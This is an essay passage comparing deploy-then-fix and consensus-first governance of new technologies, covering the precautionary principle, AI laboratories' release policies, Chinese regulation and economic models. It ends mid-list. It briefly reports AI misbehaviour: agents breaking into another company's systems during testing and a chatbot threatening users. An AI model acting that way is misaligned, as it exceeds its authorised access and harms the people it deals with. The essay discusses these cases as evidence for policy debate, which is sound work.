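# Deploy-Then-Fix and Consensus-First Approaches to New Technology, and How Fast Each Found and Corrected Harms

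## The two approaches and how to compare their records

Under a deploy-then-fix approach, a developer releases a new technology before anyone understands its harms well, and corrects them as they appear. Under a consensus-first approach, the developer or a regulator withholds the technology until it has passed agreed tests, or until scientists or the public broadly agree that it should go ahead. Most software is released under the first approach, while makers of medicines and airliners need permission before they can sell them.

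Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, use the legal terms "permissive" and "protective" for the two approaches. The permissive approach has been the default in most countries since at least the Industrial Revolution. Anyone may try to sell an invention, general laws on safety and liability apply, and the state steps in when harm appears. The protective approach is an exception that legislatures have made for particular fields, mostly since the 1960s. Before selling a new medicine, for example, a company must show, usually through years of trials, that the drug is safe and effective and that the factory can make it to a consistent quality.

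Few technologies sit right at either end of this range. A moratorium is closest to the consensus-first end, since nobody may use the technology until some authority lifts the ban. Licensing allows use by those who meet set criteria. A clinical trial exposes a limited number of supervised volunteers to the technology, usually in phases, before general sale. Staged release widens access in steps, with a decision at each one to continue, pause or withdraw. OpenAI's "iterative deployment" is nearer the deploy-then-fix end. It is the practice of releasing successive AI systems and using the lessons of each to make the next safer.

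Larouche and Yu think that a given invention must fall under one approach or the other. That seems right for legal presumptions, since a company either needs permission or doesn't, but the approaches can mix in practice. Drug regulators already grant faster or conditional approvals for promising treatments, and some AI developers hold back products that no law obliges them to hold back. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses one such choice, Anthropic's release of its model Mythos Preview. A public release gives the newest model to both defenders and attackers, while a pre-release gives it only to defenders and leaves attackers one generation behind. In that analysis, the effect on welfare depends on the size of the jump between generations, not on the model's absolute capability.

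### Precaution, proof and agreement

Defenders of the consensus-first approach usually cite the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protective measures. Its weak and strong forms differ greatly.

The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when the damage may be serious or irreversible. The principle does not require anyone to ban anything, or developers to prove that their products are safe.

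The strong form of the precautionary principle came out of a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the closing statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants dropped the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible. They also moved the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes an activity.

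In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) finds the weak versions of the principle close to a truism and the strong ones useless because they give no direction. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against risky steps rules out all of them. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe leaves patients with the disease in the meantime. Sunstein adds that the effect of the principle depends on what the proponent has to show, and he borrows a scale from the lawyer Richard Stewart. Under the mildest version, uncertainty should not preclude regulation. A firmer version adds a safety margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. A stricter one requires the best available technology unless proponents show that there is no appreciable risk, and the strictest prohibits the activity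 outright unless they show the same.

Defenders of the precautionary principle answer the charge of paralysis by arguing that the reversed burden of proof requires proof only up to some threshold. Critics often take it as a demand for absolute certainty, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The same article describes the philosopher Daniel Steel's proposal to recommend a precaution only if the same version of the principle does not also count against it, and to choose the cheapest of those that remain. This seems to rescue the principle but makes it much less automatic, because someone still has to pick the threshold, and competent people pick differently. In 2021, for example, the American regulator approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. The European Medicines Agency recommended against it and Japan's regulator turned it down, though all three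 work under a protective approach.

Aduhelm's second problem, which Larouche and Yu also describe, was that it did not gain acceptance even after regulators approved it. Insurers hesitated to cover it, few doctors prescribed it, and its maker abandoned it in 2024. Proof of safety and agreement to proceed are different conditions, though people often use the word "precaution" for both. The Wingspread participants asked separately for proof from the proponent and for an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes the people the activity might affect. A drug regulator requires proof but does not hold a vote. A moratorium that waits for public agreement can continue after specialists' doubts are resolved, or end by political decision while there is still little evidence.

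*The PP and innovation*, the OECD's chapter on the precautionary principle, gives an example of the gap. In 2021 the European Commission's research centre concluded that nuclear operators could prevent or avoid all the potentially harmful impacts of nuclear power, but the policy debate continued to focus on extreme accidents. People may misperceive the risk, or they may care more about a rare catastrophe than about the average outcome, and a technical report can't decide for them how much weight to give each.

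The difference between testing and deliberation affects how fast harms are found. A test can reveal harms by exposing people, animals or a simulation to the technology. Deliberation alone cannot do this, though a wider group of participants may think of harms the developer hadn't planned to test for. Economists have formal models of this difference between learning by use and learning by waiting.

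### Permissionless innovation and the two errors

Under the opposing idea, permissionless innovation, the law should by default let people experiment with new technologies and business models. Adam Thierer, in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), defends it mainly by arguing that people find out what is wrong with a technology by using it, so a rule that stops trial and error also stops them from learning from the errors. He adds that rules made in advance can miss real harms as well as target imaginary ones, because people don't write tests for problems they haven't thought of.

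Research on AI systems gives this some support. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists reasons why evaluation before release falls short: the data a system receives may drift, users may change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and new uses may emerge, as with Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), researchers used language models to sort social media posts about AI by the type of harm described, and quickly found specific complaints that complement experts' lists of harms. They explicitly do not endorse ever-faster release on that basis.

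Thierer would allow exceptions to deploy-then-fix. He would reserve the most extreme advance controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life, and he puts autonomous weapons in that class. For other technologies, he would rely on courts, recalls and consumer law. The serious disagreement is therefore over which technologies belong in the exception and who has to make the case for putting them there. The OECD would prefer regulators to spend less time on that yes-or-no decision and more on the terms of use, through small pilots, periodic impact reviews and gradual scaling up.

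Under either approach, a regulator will sometimes block something safe (a false positive, or Type I error) or allow something harmful (a false negative, or Type II error). Larouche and Yu describe the protective approach as accepting more wrongly blocked inventions in order to let fewer harmful ones through, and the permissive approach as making the opposite trade-off. With the same evidence, reducing one type of error increases the other, so regulators need better evidence to reduce both.

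The choice of default also affects how much evidence there is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Arcuri with the argument that a company that has to show safety has a reason to study its product, whereas one that may sell until somebody proves harm might prefer not to look. Defenders of the permissive default usually reply that the threat of large damages awards gives companies a reason to investigate. But Larouche and Yu point out that digital services largely escape this pressure. Product liability law generally does not cover services that have no physical form, and around the turn of the century both the United States and the European Union gave online intermediaries broad immunity, which the EU has since cut back. Deploy-then-fix in the digital sector has therefore largely lacked one of the main pressures on firms to correct harms.

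Strict approval can miss harms too. Trial samples may not represent the patients who later take the drug, and Larouche and Yu note that surveillance after sale is often limited where regulators rely mainly on testing beforehand. The usual estimate is that adverse reactions to medicines kill 197,000 people a year in the EU. That figure is some 25 years old, extrapolates from American data, and presumably includes many side effects that doctors already knew about. Even so, harms plainly continue to emerge after approval.

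### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it emerge and obstruct control.

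The dilemma is a problem for both approaches. Passing tests before release gives less assurance than it seems to if early study cannot reveal a technology's social consequences. Under deploy-then-fix, if a technology becomes entrenched through use, people learn about its harms just as they become hard to fix. The OECD, citing the European Environment Agency, describes a further problem with products that change quickly. By the time researchers have firm evidence of harm, the maker has modified the product and can again claim that it is safe.

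Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to respond to the dilemma by favouring technologies that they could correct later. That meant keeping several options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and managing entrenchment early. Many small units are easier to change than a few large, specialised, expensive ones. By this reasoning, staged release is an attempt to learn about a technology while it is still easy to change. It should work for harms that appear among the first few thousand users, but may not work for those that arise only when nearly everyone uses the technology.

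### Four dates and three lags

Comparing a gene therapy with a chatbot requires a measure that fits both. Four dates will do for most cases:

- first exposure, when the technology first reaches people, including volunteers in a trial;
- first credible sign, when someone has evidence of a harm that a competent outsider would take seriously;
- public disclosure, when outsiders could know of that sign;
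- effective correction, when a change measurably reduces the harm.

The detection lag runs from first exposure to the first credible sign of harm. The disclosure lag runs from that sign to public disclosure, and the correction lag runs from the same sign to effective correction. These two lags overlap, so adding them would count some months twice. The comparison should also record how many people were exposed to the technology before the correction and whether anyone could undo the harm. There is a precedent for part of this method in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), for which the agency asked case-study contributors to identify the dates of early warnings and analyse how people had used them.

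Suppose a company invents an earbud that plays tones to help people sleep. Nobody knows that it gives one user in 1,000 a rare and permanent kind of hearing loss soon after they start using it. In one version, the company puts it on sale at once. After 18 months, a staff audiologist spots the pattern in customer complaints, and nine months later a newspaper prints her memo. Nine months after that, a software update cuts the volume and new cases stop. In the other version, the company first runs a trial with 2,000 volunteers.

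| | Sold at once | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| First exposure | 1 January 2020 | 1 January 2020 |
| First credible sign | 1 July 2021 | 1 January 2022 |
| Public disclosure | 1 April 2022 | 1 February 2022 |
| Effective correction | 1 January 2023 | 1 April 2022 |
| Detection lag | 18 months | 24 months |
| Disclosure lag | 9 months | 1 month |
| Correction lag | 18 months | 3 months |
| People exposed before correction | 400,000 | 2,000 |
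| Expected permanent injuries | 400 | 2 |

Selling the earbud at once finds the harm six months sooner but injures 200 times as many people. If 100,000 of the buyers had started by July 2021, then 300 of the 400 injuries came after the company's first sign of harm, during the correction lag. The trial can miss the harm, however. With 2,000 volunteers and a risk of one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no case is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%. The earbud would then be certified as safe and sold even though it still injures people. For 27 months, the trial also keeps everyone else from using a product that may well help them sleep, which the table does not take into account.

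These dates are harder to establish in real cases than in invented ones. The first credible sign of harm can be dated only from documents that have surfaced, so a company whose files have come out in court will tend to show an earlier sign, and a longer correction lag, than one whose files remain private. An announced remedy counts as a correction only once someone has measured an effect. The records of young technologies also look better than they should, because a product that has been on sale for four years cannot yet have a detection lag of ten years. Any harm that takes that long to detect is still undiscovered.

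### Why speed alone misleads

The record mostly leaves out harms that were prevented. If a company abandons a drug after a bad animal study, there is no first human exposure from which to measure a lag, and usually no case history, so the best results of the consensus-first approach are missing. Some of its worst results are missing too, and can't be dated either. Larouche and Yu describe a grey zone of inventions that firms never pursue because approval would cost too much, some of which would have done good. They also cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1973 that the delay and expense of American drug regulation could themselves increase illness and death.

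The cases on record depend on who collected them. Every case study in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume concerned a missed harm. According to Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the volume's editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner then gathered 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and confirmed four: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

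That result is probably not decisive, because a case counted as a false alarm only if it had actually been regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. That is hard to show for almost any risk. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier publication of the same analysis used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. His objection does not show that the unsettled cases were false alarms, but it does mean that the four confirmed cases are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often precautionary regulation is mistaken.

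Reports of harm have a different bias. At the same risk per user, a product with 100 million users will draw more complaints than one with 10,000, and usually draw the first one sooner. A developer who makes reporting easy will also look worse than one who does not. Raw incident counts are therefore of little use without the number of users, or preferably the hours of use or miles driven, and some account of how hard people looked for harm.

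How quickly a harm is found and corrected depends as much on the kind of harm as on the approach. David Gee's *More or less precaution?* (European Environment Agency, 2013) contrasts long delays with a few quick responses. More than 40 years passed, from the 1940s to the 1980s, before knowledge about smoking and lung cancer was used to protect public health. With the hormone drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP, four to seven human cases were enough for prompt regulation. DES and vinyl chloride caused very rare cancers, and DBCP reduced sperm counts. Under either approach, a handful of very rare cancers is easier to notice than a small rise in a common complaint.

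Finally, legislatures choose strict approval where they presume that the risk is high, so a simple comparison of drugs with apps mostly reflects differences between the technologies rather than between the approaches. Comparing the same technology under different regimes would be better. Larouche and Yu suspect, however, that the treatment of a given sector varies less between countries than treatment varies across sectors within one country. If so, split decisions like the one over Aduhelm would be fairly scarce.

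## The positions of AI laboratories, Chinese platform firms and their critics

Among AI laboratories, OpenAI has made the fullest case for deploy-then-fix, though it started by withholding the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, for fear of malicious use. After announcing the model in February 2019, OpenAI demonstrated it to selected news outlets, then released a partial version and, some months later, the whole model. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academics thought the fears overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt. People still disagree about what the episode showed.

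### How OpenAI came to favour release

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an online interface. It started with a private test group, reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports the results and is more specific than most of the company's later statements on the subject.

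OpenAI's staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but they caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and the staff came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the bigger risk.

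This is decent evidence that use reveals things that advance analysis misses. But OpenAI learned about the length cap from a pilot, and it said its pilots involved a small number of customers, so the example supports staged release at least as well as mass release. The company did not give the dates needed to calculate how long detection or correction took. The number of people it caught is also weak evidence of how many it missed, a question OpenAI raised itself. It admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy. In a footnote, it added that it was not recommending the same approach for every developer or AI system, because some models would benefit more than others from study before release.

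In *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, OpenAI wrote that laboratory work could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its systems, and that society needed time to adjust to more capable AI. By 2025 it had added a theory of how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive at a "discontinuous" moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could practice for the moment only by treating weak systems with outsized caution, which is how OpenAI now explained its handling of GPT-2. The company had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and it concluded that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

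OpenAI's doctrine rests on three claims: that use reveals problems that tests miss, that gradual release gives society time to adapt, and that developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. The experience with GPT-3 is mostly evidence about the first claim. Whether the other two hold depends much more on how fast and how much AI changes.

### Whether each system resembles the last

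Lessons from one system apply to the next only if the two are similar enough. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI's models fit that description, since some could differ greatly from anything the company had deployed before.

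In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with iterative deployment for current models, given proper precautions, but rejects the premise that AI progress is continuous. He counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible jumps since GPT-2. He worries that between one model and the next, existing precautions will stop working or no longer match the threats, though he doesn't expect AI to go overnight from useless to all-powerful. He thinks this is likely to happen just as new capabilities make such failures more dangerous, because those capabilities would be a key cause of the breakdown. He considers iterative deployment a good policy only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

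OpenAI conceded part of this in 2025, when it described insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Its doctrine also allows exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might keep the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI referred readers to its Preparedness Framework, a separate document on evaluating and managing severe risks, for the hard decisions about when to make these exceptions.

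Even if AI capabilities grow smoothly, they may grow too quickly for anyone to learn from one generation before the next arrives. In the earbud example, the first credible sign of hearing loss took 18 months to appear. A company that released a new model every six months would have been launching its fourth by then. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

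Faster progress also weakens the claim that gradual release gives society time to adapt. Mowshowitz describes the launch of ChatGPT as a starting gun and says it massively increased use of language models, interest in them and spending on them. Because of the launch, the public learned about the technology earlier, but the next systems presumably came earlier too. It is hard to say whether society gained time on balance, and OpenAI's 2025 statement does not address the question.

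### Brundage's and Robinson's objections

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first author of its 2022 lessons, publicly objected in March 2025 to the company's new account of GPT-2. He had been closely involved in the release and said that no part of it had assumed a sudden jump to AGI. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which he considered entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and the company otherwise keeps releasing products. According to Nolan, he nevertheless praised most of the document.

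Brundage seems right about what OpenAI did, since a partial release followed by a full one is a staged release by any normal definition. If withholding the full GPT-2 model was an overreaction, OpenAI should have released it sooner, and perhaps should release later models sooner as well. If it was an early case of iterative deployment, it shows that a developer can check a worrying possibility by delaying full release for a few months. Mowshowitz points out that critics had wanted the full model published openly at once, before anyone knew that its effects would be negligible, and that OpenAI could not have switched it off afterwards.

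OpenAI's chief executive has since moved some way towards Brundage's version. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but says it led the company to discover iterative deployment. He also wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence came in, which is closer to the precautionary principle than to permissionless innovation.

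David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, goes further in his criticism. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, the most advanced of their time. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in an essay for The Atlantic explaining his resignation, quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In the passages that appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that finding problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to take the kind of care that nuclear power and aviation require, with layers of backup and slow planning,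 so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. A spokesperson also said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That same week, OpenAI shelved a launch after the model failed its safety tests, so its tests can sometimes stop a release.

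But one of the failures Robinson cited happened during testing, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Delaying a model's release does not prevent harm that occurs while the developer is still training and testing it. In such cases, the date of first exposure comes before the launch. OpenAI's promise of tighter security in its testing systems is therefore a better answer to Robinson than its promise to hold models back.

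In 2025 OpenAI itself named nuclear power and aerospace among the models for its layered defences, so the comparison with nuclear power is closer to the company's stated views than it might appear. Much of the dispute is over whether OpenAI does what it says. The best reply to Robinson is probably that nuclear engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models, and that aviation reached its present standards partly by investigating crashes. AI companies can copy the backups and the slow planning, but the equivalent knowledge of AI models doesn't exist yet. Robinson could fairly respond that this is a reason to slow down. He also warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values.

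### Thresholds and speed limits

Anthropic and Google DeepMind release models commercially every few months, but neither has ever adopted deploy-then-fix as a doctrine. Under their safety frameworks, precautions depend on a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company reviews the case that the model is safe. The September 2025 version extends these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities. It dropped the unconditional form of that commitment in February 2026, arguing that it would achieve little by pausing while competitors continued.

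These frameworks are consensus-first only in a limited sense. The developer has to pass tests before release, but it also writes the tests, and nobody else has to agree. A company can adopt such tests without waiting for a legislature, but it can also change them when they become inconvenient.

Amodei's essays show more clearly than the frameworks how Anthropic thinks speed and caution should be balanced. He describes the company's approach as a middle way between not building AI, which would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and building it recklessly fast. In his September 2026 essay, he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current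 models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei argues for learning from advanced systems, but most of the learning he has in mind could happen inside a laboratory, so his argument supports building capable models more clearly than releasing them to the public. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access like that of employees, to check that the companies keep their commitments and to report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for competitors. If the evaluators are free to publish what they find, the arrangement should shorten the disclosure lag in particular, because people outside the company would no longer depend on it to tell them.

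Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He proposed legislation that would include testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment.

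Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50. After reading the second, he revised that to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop the car. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei had previously called for a 60-day wait. Amodei presents the shorter wait as an experiment and a small first step, so the criticism is fair to the pledge but perhaps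 not to his whole plan, which relies mostly on legislation and agreement between companies.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Altman backed pacing AI development in September 2026 and accepted that it would have drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, he and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still think it imperative to build smarter AI, but now want limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, and that safeguards would have to be in place before each increase. For the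 most advanced systems, this amounts to staged release with a test at each stage. The position is very different from that of 2025, when OpenAI mainly stressed what it could learn from putting models into use.

### Small steps and state filing in China

Chinese internet companies developed their own version of deploy-then-fix well before ChatGPT. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, is known for the phrase "small steps, fast running" (*xiaobu kuaipao*). Its founder, Ma Huateng, wrote in a 2012 open letter to business partners that each update may be imperfect, but a team that finds and fixes one or two small problems every day will have a polished product in less than a year. Firms combine this with "grey release", in which they give a new version to a small share of users, watch the results, and then widen access or withdraw it.

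Tencent's practice meets Trager's condition better than OpenAI's does, because Tencent's changes are small and frequent and the firm can usually reverse them. But the practice is mainly a way to improve products. It should quickly reveal faults that crash an app or drive users away. A harm that builds up slowly, or that appears in the firm's statistics as people spending more time on the app, could persist through many grey releases without anyone treating it as a fault.

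The government's counterpart to this practice is "inclusive and prudent" regulation. The State Council's regulations on the business environment, in force since 2020, require officials to give new technologies and business models room to develop while ensuring quality and safety. Officials may not simply ban them or leave them unregulated. This is a middle position in principle, but how permissive it is depends on whether officials emphasise "inclusive" or "prudent".

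Chinese regulators have emphasised prudence in generative AI more than outsiders often assume. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, repeat the phrase "inclusive and prudent". They also require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most general-purpose chatbots, so a firm can't just release one and fix it later. Firms can still iterate before release, because the measures exempt development and internal use that involve no service to the public in mainland China. An app that uses a model already on file needs only a lighter registration with the local authority, which leaves room for small, fast changes to products.

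Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Much of the regulatory system concerns what a model generates, including politically forbidden content, so a service can pass the assessment without being shown to be safe in the sense that Robinson or Amodei has in mind.

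Chinese regulation has also been stricter before release than after it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. It found that China was among those that required developers to register models, but it found no Chinese requirement for regular monitoring reports after deployment or for reports of substantial incidents. The EU had enacted both. The finding on incidents may be slightly harsh, because China's Interim Measures require providers who discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. But that duty covers only one kind of harm, and informing the authorities does not inform the public. Such a system can block a bad product before launch and still take a long time to disclose problems that get past the assessment.

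### Consensus as a condition for superintelligence

The clearest consensus-first position in AI is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead. Because the prohibition would apply to development as well as release, it would cover the testing stage at which some of the failures of 2026 occurred.

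The most serious objection is that a ban may make the required scientific consensus impossible to reach. Researchers can't agree on how to control a kind of system they have never been able to study, and on Amodei's account even the models of 2023 were too weak to be informative. The statement is also very short, and its signatories don't specify who would measure the consensus or how much dissent it would allow. A prohibition that binds only some countries could leave the technology to the others, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt.

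Supporters have a reasonable answer to the point about learning. They want to ban only superintelligence, so researchers could still study existing models, which Amodei himself calls an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, researchers can learn a great deal without building more advanced systems. This answer is weaker if Mowshowitz is right about sudden changes between models, because even a thorough understanding of current systems might not apply to later ones. But such changes would be at least as much of a problem for OpenAI, which hopes to learn from one system how to make the next one safe. The objection about other countries is harder to answer, and depends on whether governments could verify a ban.

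The two sides are closer on public agreement than their slogans suggest. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight and that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds within which AI operates, though it admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman wrote in April 2026 that there would probably be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". In November, he and his co-authors declared that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI and the statement's signatories differ mainly on what to do by default in the meantime. OpenAI would keep building until it judged that a problem required a halt,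 whereas the signatories would not start until others were satisfied.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues criticise the call for "evidence-based AI policy", under which governments should wait for good evidence of harm before they regulate. In 2024, for example, members of Congress opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Casper and colleagues argue that applying a high standard of proof too early makes evidence harder to obtain, because developers hold much of it and have little reason to share it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats against users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The harm counts as corrected under the four-date scheme, but outside researchers learned little that they could apply to other systems.

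The available evidence is skewed in other ways. It is easier to test a model for openly offensive statements than for subtle bias, and easier to run a standard test than to measure effects on society. Companies that regulation would affect also conduct or fund much of the research. The paper warns that industries used calls for more research to delay action in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

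Their proposal distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must list nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing understanding. They list 15 possible measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, monitoring after deployment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

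Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may later obtain the documents and use them in court. A company that follows this advice does not create the records needed to date the first credible sign of a harm. If the law requires every developer to keep such records and lets courts compare them, a careful developer no longer looks worse than one that wrote nothing down.

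The strongest reply to Casper and colleagues is that the people they criticise mostly ask for less than the paper's title suggests. One prominent academic call for evidence-based policy set a high standard of proof only for "highly committal" policy. It also supported incident reporting and monitoring, as Casper and colleagues do, but did not say what regulators should do about either. On that reading, the two camps mostly agree about moratoriums and bans. The historical parallels also share a weakness with the European Environment Agency's case studies, because both come from debates where the suspected risk turned out to be real, and cases where an industry asked for more research and was right are less likely to be remembered.

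Process rules also create paperwork, which Casper and colleagues call practically negligible beside the risks. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome items, such as risk assessments and staged deployment. This is less reassuring for a small developer without a compliance department. Casper and colleagues also concede that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but see no problem with that if the evidence is what persuades policymakers.

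A harder problem is that people can discount the information they have. The paper's own example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986. Its nine earlier successes were one reason engineers neglected the safety warnings before that launch.

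## Economic models of learning about harm by using and by waiting

Economists who model new technologies mostly think it is rational to be reassured as the Challenger engineers were, because the longer a technology runs without trouble, the less likely it is to be dangerous. They disagree about what a government should do before it knows whether a technology is harmful. In some models it should spread the technology quickly so that any harm shows up soon, and in others it should hold back.

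The decision-maker in these models is usually an imaginary "social planner" who weighs everyone's gains and losses and chooses how widely people use the technology. No government is that powerful or impartial, so the models are more useful for showing which assumptions lead to which advice than for forecasting. The economists had AI in mind, but most of the mathematics would apply to other technologies.

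### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the case for early use with a model of two periods. It has five quantities:

- b, the benefit per period if everyone uses the technology;
- d, the damage per period if everyone uses it and it turns out to be harmful, where d is greater than b;
- µ, the planner's initial probability that it is harmful;
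- δ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the second period relative to the first;
- x, first-period use as a share of full use.

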